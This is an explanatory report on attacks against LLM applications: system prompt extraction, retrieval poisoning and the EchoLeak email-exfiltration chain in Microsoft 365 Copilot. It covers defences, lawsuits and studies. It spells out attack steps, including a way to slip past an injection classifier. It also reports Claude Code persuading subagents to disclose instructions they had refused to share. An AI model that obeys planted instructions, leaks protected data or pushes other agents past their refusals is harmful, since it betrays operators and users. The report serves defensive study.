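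This is a plausible explanation of how a request in the latest message can outweigh a standing rule, but the evidence is a correlation in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Low attention to the instruction could be a result of the model already starting to comply with the request, rather than the cause.

### What the defences cost

To compare defences, Yang and colleagues built a test set of 50 realistic system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored each defence from 1 to 10 on how much of the prompt leaked and on how good the answers to ordinary questions were. They tested seven existing defences of three types:

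- Four add text to the prompt, such as a decoy prompt.
- PromptKeeper checks each reply for statistical signs of a leak and suppresses suspicious ones.
- PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned numbers that have a similar effect on the model, so there is no text to repeat.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the three models, show the trade-off. The last row is the researchers' own defence, AREA.

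| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Added text (four defences) | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptKeeper relies on ordinary replies being statistically alike. Real applications get open-ended questions with varied answers, so it flags many harmless replies. PromptObfuscation and SysVec learn the prompt's effect from a limited set of examples, which don't cover every case in a long list of rules, so the assistant may lose some of them. Losing a refund rule would probably be a bigger problem for the kettle shop than a customer reading the rules.

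AREA leaves the prompt as it is and adds a secrecy instruction with a fixed refusal sentence. Directly after the instruction comes a soft prompt, a short run of trained vectors in the positions where words would normally go. Training changes only these vectors and has three aims:

1. The first token of the reply should give more attention to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message.
2. Attacks should get the refusal sentence. Twenty example attacks were enough for this.
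3. Ordinary questions should get nearly the same answers as before.

Training AREA takes about 9 minutes per system prompt on one high-end chip, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the two defences that replace the prompt. On average across the tests, its answer quality was more than 33% better than theirs, with similar protection. AREA also kept its advantage in three agents that the researchers built on a larger model, where PromptObfuscation impaired the agent with the most rules. These results don't settle whether attention drift causes leaks, because AREA's training also targets refusals directly.

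AREA's protection weakens against a persistent attacker. In the hardest test, the attacker tried many variants and kept those whose replies were closest to the true prompt. After 90 rounds, similarity in meaning reached about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is identical, which is within the range for the four added-text defences in the ordinary tests. Most of what leaked was paraphrase. The result is an upper bound because a real attacker has no true prompt to compare with, but a competitor trying to copy an application could probably work from a paraphrase.

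Many operators can't use AREA because it is a defence for platforms that hold the model's weights, and an operator that buys access to someone else's model can usually send only text. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose AdvGuard, which checks messages before they reach the model. A classifier first examines each message for an undisguised attempt to extract the system prompt. AdvGuard then links similar messages within a session and looks for patterns that suggest somebody is assembling the prompt piece by piece. It caught 91% to 100% of attacks across several kinds of traffic, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.4%.

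If that worst rate applied to a real service, AdvGuard would block up to 340 of every 10,000 harmless messages. It is designed for an attacker who stays within one session, so it doesn't cover someone who spreads the questions over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues report a measured reduction in leakage and don't claim to guarantee confidentiality.

### A secret code in 363 models

The small models in the defence tests are much weaker than the models operators can now buy. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tested 363 models in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026), all available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. They gave each model a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code. They counted a model as captured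 once the exact code appeared in a reply.

The agent captured 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. The capture rate without those 17 is about 86%. Few captures needed an elaborate technique. In roughly 240 of the 296, the agent asked for a reworked version of the instructions, such as a translation, and the output included the code unchanged.

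Many of the 50 models that did not reveal the code are recent frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 revealed it. GPT-5 did not, though the newer GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did. In the last phase, the researcher steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had resisted, and the agent got the code from one more.

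The 86% rate counts a single success in any number of attempts as a capture, so it is not the chance that one query works. The code also had no meaning, and Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might protect a credit card number more carefully. For the 50 models that did not reveal the code, the result shows only that these techniques failed. The models were also tested without any application around them. For complete applications, Serpa and colleagues cite Ogundoyin and colleagues, who in 2025 found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to prompt extraction, close to the rates on the six platforms.

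A filter outside the model that searched each reply for the secret code would have blocked all 296 captures, because a capture required the exact code. Such a filter takes only a few lines to write and is more reliable for this purpose than the instruction was. An attacker who knew about the filter would ask for the code in some encoded form, so the filter doesn't make it safe to leave a secret in the prompt.

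Zheng and colleagues' automated agent succeeded with all 41 commercial models in at most 20 attempts each. It chose among 28 extraction strategies, favouring those that had worked and those it had rarely tried. This result does not necessarily contradict the 50 holdouts, because a model can describe its rules without revealing a marked secret. Zheng and colleagues counted a success when repeated attempts produced similar descriptions of the instructions, which is much easier to achieve than extracting an exact code.

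Their measure may also count invented prompts. Of the 41 models, 26.8% misidentified their own developer, which suggests that some of the recovered "prompts" were plausible guesses. The best evidence for the method comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which disclosed its own instructions when asked, then persuaded its subagents to disclose theirs after they had first refused. The researchers compared one subagent's disclosed instructions with text that others had recovered from the software package and found a similarity of 0.94.

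### OpenEvidence against Pathway and Doximity

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered with the identification number of a real clinician in Florida, which gave him unlimited access. It also alleges that in November 2024 he sent dozens of queries designed to extract the system prompt, many disguised as medical questions.

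OpenEvidence accepted that competitors may test each other's products, which it compared to tasting a rival's soda, but argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe. Its claims included theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, circumvention of technical protections, breach of the terms of use and unfair competition. It alleged that Pathway had obtained all or part of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet confirm.

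Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) attacked that gap. Pathway described the episode as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It said that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number and had used his real name and email address. It also accused OpenEvidence's staff of opening Pathway accounts with invalid numbers, and added that OpenEvidence had not shown its system prompt even to the court under seal. Like the complaint, the memorandum gives only one party's account.

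Pathway also argued that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to Perko's *Trade Secrets and AI*, a lawyer's commentary written with help from GPT-5. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by examining it, can be a strong defence against a trade-secret claim. OpenEvidence would answer that Mullie got in under a false identity and deceived the chatbot. Perko saw the case as the first meaningful test of whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

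The Pathway suit never reached trial. In June 2025 OpenEvidence also sued Doximity, a larger company that runs a platform for doctors. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* summarises the allegation as an attempt to extract trade secrets with misappropriated personal information and sophisticated prompts. Doximity's purchase of Pathway became public in August 2025, and in September Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case against it, calling it an effort to stifle competition. In October OpenEvidence withdrew the whole Pathway suit, citing the purchase. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence could still refile the claims and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case.

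Doximity filed counterclaims for false advertising and defamation. In November 2025, OpenEvidence asked the court to dismiss them, calling them an attempt to distract from Doximity's own misconduct, Bloomberg Law reported. Later that month, two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for a smear campaign, according to Law360.

On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge that they had reached a settlement in principle, though they were still fighting over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled. So no trial established whether either competitor obtained any part of the prompt, or whether extracting a prompt through a chat window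 is theft.

The alleged attack's data flow resembles that of the travel planner's leak. A user sent text across the chat boundary, and the reply could have contained the prompt. Checking that the identification number belonged to the person registering might have kept an impostor out, but it would not have protected the prompt, since a genuine clinician could send the same queries.

### Whether disclosure matters

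OpenEvidence called its system prompt a "crown jewel" that distilled years of investment, and said only a handful of employees could see it. Yang and colleagues also treat prompts as valuable intellectual property, because every leaked prompt in their study contained enough of the application's logic to reconstruct or clone it.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* takes the opposite position. Operators should not treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and disclosure is not the real risk. The real faults are a password stored in the prompt, or a permission check that the operator has left to the model, and both exist before anyone reads the prompt. OWASP adds that attackers can work out most of an application's rules from its replies, without ever seeing the wording. (Its 2026 list renames the category "hidden context exposure".)

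OpenEvidence and OWASP disagree partly about who the adversary is. OpenEvidence was worried about competitors copying its product, while OWASP is mainly concerned with attackers who want data or access. OpenEvidence's concern applies to all 1,064 leaks, but OWASP's applies to at most about 15% of them, most clearly to the 17 or so applications with exposed keys and other access secrets.

OWASP seems mostly right on security. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, a programming agent, that let attackers use details from a leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and extract configuration files. The leak made the attack easier, but the tool itself needed fixing, because hiding the prompt again would have left the tool open to anyone who guessed how it worked.

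OWASP's own examples are less consistent. In one, a bank's chatbot reveals a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that an attacker could use this to exceed the limit. That works only if the limit exists solely in the prompt and the bank's payment system doesn't enforce it.

Some rules do lose value when people know them, even if they are properly enforced. Suppose the kettle shop moves its £100 rule into the refund tool, which then blocks any larger refund until staff approve it. A dishonest customer who has read the prompt can still keep every claim at £99. The shop can reduce this risk by leaving the number out of the prompt and having the tool report only that a request needs approval. A patient customer might find the threshold by trial and error, but the attempts would appear in the log.

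The commercial value of a prompt depends on how much of the product it makes up. Somebody who copies the prompt of a GPT Store application may have copied nearly the whole product, so the loss to its developer could be real. OpenEvidence said its product also included a model trained for medicine, a constant supply of new research and a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, none of which a competitor would get from the prompt. Nobody has yet measured how much a stolen prompt helps a copyist. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores do not show whether the leaked text is useful to an attacker.

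Pathway Medical pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts in its documentation. This suggests that most of the value lies elsewhere, but Anthropic's main asset is its models, which nobody can copy from a prompt. Its example is therefore weak evidence about how much prompts are worth to a one-person business on the GPT Store. It is better evidence about security, because Anthropic has to assume that attackers have read the published prompts, and its protections have to work anyway.

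Other companies' system prompts are public even though the companies did not choose to publish them. Serpa and colleagues describe public repositories that collect the extracted prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. A before-and-after study of those products could show whether disclosure led to copying or new attacks.

An operator can run the publication test on its own prompt before release by listing what a stranger could do after reading it. If the stranger could use a key, get a refund or open someone else's records, whatever makes that possible should move out of the prompt and into code. The remaining risk is mainly copying, and imperfect defences still have some use against it. Trade-secret law protects only information whose owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Perko warns that terms of use alone may not be enough, and calls technical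 controls and audit logs critical. A detector such as AdvGuard could therefore help an operator's legal case even if a determined attacker got past it.

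## Retrieval override: planted documents that change a system's answers

Retrieval override mostly works by bringing someone else's text into the application through document search, whereas a system prompt leak exposes the operator's own text. The usual harm is a wrong answer to a legitimate question, but planted text can also be used to steal data, as in the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

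### From two million passages to five

An application usually can't fit its whole document store into the context window, so it searches for the passages most likely to help. A typical search has five steps:

1. Splitting: program code cuts each document into passages, or chunks, of perhaps 100 words.
2. Embedding: a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
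3. Scoring: when a question arrives, the application turns it into a vector too and computes how similar it is to the stored ones.
4. Selection: the application keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a number the operator chooses. Some applications then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate together and reorders them.
5. Assembly: the server adds the selected passages to the context window.

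A common similarity score is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. With vectors of two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a returns policy at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A frying-pan review at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against the same question. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The score reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true or who wrote it.

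Suppose the kettle shop has grown into a marketplace with two million passages in its store, mostly reviews. An attacker has posted five reviews that claim a 12-month returns period. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the search gives these invented scores:

| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted review A | 0.91 |
| 2 | Planted review B | 0.90 |
| 3 | Planted review C | 0.89 |
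| 4 | Planted review D | 0.87 |
| 5 | Returns policy | 0.84 |
| 6 | Planted review E | 0.83 |
| 7 | Help article on returning a toaster | 0.79 |

With k = 5, the model reads four planted reviews and one true policy. The attacker wrote only 0.00025% of the store but 80% of the retrieved text. If the policy had used more formal wording and scored 0.82, the fifth review would have replaced it, and nothing in the context window would have contradicted the planted reviews. A large store gives little protection, because the planted reviews compete only with the few passages on the same question.

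### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment. The attacker can add a few texts to the store but can't read the store or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker can't query the retriever (the search component) either. The attacker picks a wrong answer for each question in advance, and the attack succeeds if the application gives that answer.

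A planted text works only if the retriever selects it for the question and the model then produces the attacker's chosen answer from it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate piece of text for each condition. To produce the chosen answer, they had GPT-4 write a false statement of about 30 words and checked that a model given only that statement gave that answer, which took about two tries on average. To get the text retrieved, they put the question itself in front of the statement, since no text is more similar to the question than the question itself.

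They planted five texts for each of 100 factual questions per dataset, with k = 5. These are the results of the harder version with Google's PaLM 2:

| Dataset | Passages in the store | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success rate (share of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

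The attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models, including GPT-4, and was at least 94% against a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages. It was lower, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that wrote its own search queries.

Both conditions mattered. On Natural Questions, planting the bare question filled the context every time but produced the chosen answer for only 3% of questions. With the false statement alone, the retriever selected 48% of the planted texts, and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions. HotpotQA was an exception because the false statement alone was similar enough to the question to be retrieved.

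Zou and colleagues also tried four defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rates only to between 79% and 93%. A filter for high-perplexity text, which a language model predicts poorly, also flagged many clean passages, because GPT-4's false statements read like normal prose. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, since each planted text was worded differently. Retrieving more passages helped most, but even when the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them planted, the attack still worked for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

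*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This is compatible with the result at k = 50, since most of the other 45 passages probably don't answer the question. The paper also proposes its own attack, CorruptRAG. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) says that CorruptRAG needs only one planted text, which presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. This may make a correct passage look out of date.

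### Chunks, rerankers and write access

Zou and colleagues' main tests had no reranker, and each planted text went into the store as a single passage. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured what happens when the application splits a planted document. They compared the document's best chunk with the whole:

signal retention = similarity of the best chunk to the question ÷ similarity of the whole document to the question

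Rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only if this ratio was at least about 0.70. At the smallest chunk size, PoisonedRAG's median was 0.319, and all 100 test documents fell below the threshold. The researchers then built an attack in which every chunk makes sense on its own, which had a median of 0.807, with only 7% of its documents below the threshold. Small chunks therefore stop only attackers who don't plan for them. They may not even stop the original attack, because a question followed by a 30-word statement should fit into one chunk. The drop in the ratio probably applies to planted text within longer documents.

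Other studies support this. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) includes the stages that earlier tests of prompt injection skipped, and finds that a reranker alone changes how well the attacks work. *Confundo* (2026) notes that real systems don't index documents word for word, and that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. It proposes an attack trained to be more robust.

Some of the newer test set-ups are harder than PoisonedRAG's and some are easier. *InceptionRAG* (2026) retrieves 10 passages by default and includes Grok 4 Fast and Qwen 3.5 Plus among its models, though its main tests use the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants a single text, but for Natural Questions its main store has at most 127 clean passages instead of 2.7 million. Those passages belong to the test questions, so the planted text still competes with the most directly relevant ones. A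 full store would add many nearly relevant passages that could push a single planted text out of the top results.

All of these attacks require the attacker to write to the store. For a company's internal documents, that may take an insider or a stolen login. If an assistant searches the web, anyone can publish a page, and the only difficulty is getting the assistant to select it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that 7% to 30% of the sources used by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in agentic search are easy for outsiders to modify. Moderators may not catch the changes quickly. The paper gives the example of an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

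### When the document and the model disagree

A model has usually learned something about a subject in training, so a planted document may contradict the answer the model would otherwise give. *ClashEval* (2024) measured whether models follow the document or their own knowledge when the two conflict. The models it tested are now old, but the results show that following a wrong document and rejecting a correct one are separate errors.

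| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o, but the two ignored correct documents at nearly the same rate. So the better models were apparently judging the content to some extent, not just ignoring documents more often.

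That judgement depends on the model having relevant information. An attacker can avoid a conflict by choosing a data void, a subject on which neither the model nor the web has any information. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes 56 claims invented for such voids, including one, tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, that small aircraft are always red. The researchers recorded ChatGPT's answers before publishing any of their pages, so that they could attribute later changes to the pages.

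The best measurement of current products is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026). The researchers invented ten harmless topics and published one post on each topic on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI-search platforms three questions about each topic, which gave 2,100 answers. For one topic, an abstract concept, roughly a third of the 210 answers contained traces of the posts, and these came from six of the ten platforms. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most often, and DeepSeek never did.

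The study counts a topic as successful if one of its 210 answers cites a post or repeats a marker from it, which is a low bar. A citation also doesn't prove that the answer presented the claim as true. Southern (2026), apparently describing the same study in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools for the English-language web cited the made-up concept within a week but that other topics mostly failed. Two of the three sites that published the posts are Chinese, which may explain part of the difference.

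### The hot dog champion

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, either because it identified the page as false or because it hadn't picked it up yet, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported the test on 24 February.

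Germain's text was on the open web, where the search index picked it up, and it was then retrieved into the context windows of strangers' conversations. The model needed no tools to do harm because the answer itself was harmful. The attack would probably have failed if the surrounding code had required a second, independent source for any claim about a person.

Germain also found serious cases alongside the joke. AI answers included a cannabis brand's claim to be free from side effects, and press releases shaped the answers about hair transplant clinics and retirement investments. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and OpenAI had told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google no longer named any hot dog eating champion, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the hot dog claim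 fake and linked to Germain's page.

These corrections may have covered only the famous example. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police, another of Germain's inventions, the AI Overview listed his imaginary officers. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the hot dog title from Germain, but ChatGPT or Google (Germain couldn't remember which) still named him as champion. Germain thinks his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim to the title, even though the article said it was false. If he is right, a published correction can reinforce the false claim it corrects.

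Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Gizmodo reported that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. This gives publishers a reason not to cheat, but Google can penalise a page only after finding it, and the policy doesn't apply to other companies' products. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer questions about their defences, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*.

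Chatbots were still showing shoppers misleading websites in November 2026. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as copies of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The study doesn't establish that anyone designed those sites to fool chatbots, but a customer who enters her card details on one can lose money either way.

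### Answering without the approved documents

In the reverse form of retrieval override, a user gets the application to ignore the documents it should answer from. Many operators want answers only from approved material. In a typical system prompt, Zou and colleagues tell the model to answer from the retrieved passages and to say "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. Like the shop's £100 refund rule, this instruction is only a sentence in the context window.

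Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether she can repair a kettle's wiring herself. The approved articles don't cover repairs. She insists that general knowledge will do, and the model gives her instructions from its training data. Her message crosses the boundary between customer and chat server, the model uses material the shop has never reviewed, and the harm comes from a reply under the shop's name. Models can also stray from the documents without any persuasion. The right-hand column of the ClashEval table shows models keeping their own wrong answer over a correct document in 4% to 7% of cases. Wrong answers can cost a business money even without an adversary, as happened to Air Canada.

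Code outside the model can enforce part of the rule. If no approved passage scores above a set threshold, the server can send a fixed reply without running the model. It can also require a passage number for each claim and reject any number that wasn't in the retrieved set. But the customer can phrase her question so that a kettle-cleaning article passes the threshold, and the model can cite a retrieved passage that doesn't support its claim. A second model could compare each claim with its cited passage, but it would also make mistakes.

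Defending against one form of retrieval override can weaken the defence against the other. A strict instruction to trust only the documents makes it harder for a user to get unapproved answers, but it may also make the model less likely to use its own knowledge to reject a planted passage. Operators should therefore use this instruction only when they control who can write to the document store.

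### Defending the document store

Much of the research on defences concerns filters that inspect each retrieved passage before the model reads it. Many of these filters work less well than their test results suggest. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least 8 used planted passages that contained the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. In five others, the planted passages had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. A filter can score well on such tests by detecting the giveaway, which a real attacker could leave out.

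They tested this on their own reimplementation of RAGuard, a published filter. With the question at the start of each passage, RAGuard missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's passages. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, it missed 76.3%. The retriever still selected 93% of the passages after the edit, so the attacker lost little. Zou and colleagues had found only 48% in a similar comparison, so the attacker's loss apparently depends on the retrieval set-up.

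Filters also remove clean passages, which in a shop's system could include the returns policy. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how often this happens at the setting the defence would use in practice. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, a method that checks whether passages contradict each other removed 42.0% of the clean ones and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor. The first stage of another defence, TrustRAG, removed 24.4% of clean passages.

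In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences stop some attacks but can also introduce the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared. A plain attack success rate does not show these new failures. It also counts replies that mention the false answer only to reject it, unless someone checks whether each reply endorses that answer. The ranking of the defences changed with the counting method.

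Write permissions are more dependable where the operator owns the document store. If customer reviews are kept out of the search index and only two members of staff can edit it, a customer can't plant text by posting a review. Write permissions don't stop an insider or someone with a stolen staff login, and they don't help if staff upload a supplier's false document in good faith. A product that searches the open web can't use this defence.

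If the store must mix sources, the operator can record each passage's provenance, meaning where it came from and who submitted it. The record should come from the login that uploaded the document, because an attacker can write any author or date into the document itself. Code should also enforce rules based on provenance, for example that reviews can never be used to answer questions about refunds, because the model may ignore a label in the context window. The operator can't use provenance to detect a well-written falsehood from a legitimate source, a case Kumar and Sahaym exclude from their threat model, and provenance offers only weak protection if one person can open 50 accounts.

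Cross-checking compares what different sources state. A simple majority vote would have made the kettle example worse, because four planted reviews would have outvoted one policy. The application has to count independent owners instead, and independence is hard to establish on the web. The invented topics of October 2026 appeared on three unrelated sites, but one team wrote every post. In a data void, no honest source contradicts the planted one, so an application that requires two sources should reply "I don't know". That reply would have been right about hot dogs, but the two-source requirement would also block many true answers that only one page gives, such as a small restaurant's opening hours.

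Citations let a careful reader check an answer, but Germain points out that people rarely click on them and that some links lead to pages without the cited information. Software can catch the second problem by searching the page for the claim. This search doesn't detect a planted document, because the cited page does contain the false statement.

For questions with a single right answer, the operator can skip the search. The shop could keep its returns period in a database field and have the server insert the value whenever a customer asks about returns, so that no review can displace it. This works only for questions that the shop has anticipated and the server recognises.

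## Data leakage: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending an employee a malicious email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's information. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the context window. Outsiders can't query Copilot, but an email they send to an employee can end up in the context window.

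*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the attack from public information, without reproducing it.

### The path of the email

1. Arrival: the attacker's email crosses from the internet into the employee's mailbox. It carries no malware, so ordinary email security has little to detect. Microsoft also ran a classifier to catch prompt injections, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. The email never mentioned AI.
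2. Retrieval: the employee later asks Copilot a routine work question. The search selects part of the email as well as some of her private files, so an outsider's text enters the same context window as internal data. No control kept the two apart.
3. Model output: following the email, the model picks out the most sensitive information in the context window and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server. This step crosses no line on a data-flow diagram. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", because untrusted text has made the model use trusted data without the user's consent.
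4. Display: the reply crosses from Microsoft's server to the employee's screen. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside websites, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. At this point, the attack still needed her to click.
5. Automatic fetch: the researchers then had the model present the address as an image, which a browser loads without asking. The same gap in the filter let the image through. The browser still refused to contact the attacker's server, because Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which it could load images.
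6. Relay: the list included Microsoft's own domains, and a Teams service on one of them would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

An earlier version of the last step used SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version did not require this, which is why the researchers call the attack "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. To give the search more chances of a match, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many workplace subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each.

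The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the reply. The employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

Ravia says the attack could take anything in the context window, including the earlier chat and the files Copilot had fetched. The loss therefore depended partly on what the employee was discussing, and a question about a planned merger would probably have exposed more than one about the canteen.

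### Two severity scores and a fix

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the details behind the score, which describe a remote, low-complexity attack that requires no account and no action by the user. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5 instead.

Both scores are based on an equally easy attack (3.89 in the exploitability formula from the hospital example) and a high loss of confidentiality. They differ on scope, which in CVSS means whether a flaw in one component damages something that another component is responsible for protecting. Only the 9.3 score includes a change of scope, which adds 1.1 points under the CVSS formula, and a small loss of integrity, which adds 0.7. The higher score seems more accurate, since a flaw in Copilot exposed files that belonged to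 other services.

The researchers reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. As far as the researchers knew, no setting could have protected customers before the fix. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that none took place. Microsoft was better placed to know, assuming it kept the records, because the final request went through its own Teams service.

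According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot reportedly now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content and lets customers keep outside messages out of some of its answers. Stripping the links and images makes it harder to supply the attacker's address, though an email could perhaps still describe the address in words.

### Removing one condition at a time

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the application has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An image that loads automatically or a link that the user might click meets the third condition. All three conditions were present in EchoLeak.

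If Copilot had been able to read only the company's public website, the model might still have followed the email's instructions and the browser might still have contacted the attacker, but the attacker would have received nothing of value. An operator can rarely restrict access this much, because companies buy the product to use it with private data. The operator can still reduce the loss by limiting how much data each employee can open.

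If retrieval had excluded email from outside senders, the attack would have ended at step 2. Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar restriction, under which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default, use outside content only when the user asked for it, and not combine the two in one answer. This would make Copilot considerably less useful, since an account manager could no longer ask it to compare a client's email with the contract.

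The separation also has gaps. An employee might discuss salaries with Copilot and then ask it to summarise an outside email. The salaries would still be in the chat history, so the application would have to start a fresh context window for the summary. A colleague's file may also be unsafe, because the colleague may have pasted a supplier's message into it.

Blocking the route by which data left would not have stopped the prompt injection. If the chat page had displayed only plain text, the secret would have appeared in a strange web address in Copilot's reply, and the attacker would have learned nothing unless the employee opened that address. The injection might still have caused Copilot to give her a wrong answer.

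Vendors usually choose this last remedy. Willison lists 17 cases from 2023 to 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and xAI's Grok, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel. Closing the channel usually inconveniences users less than the other two remedies, because few people need an assistant's reply to load images from unknown websites.

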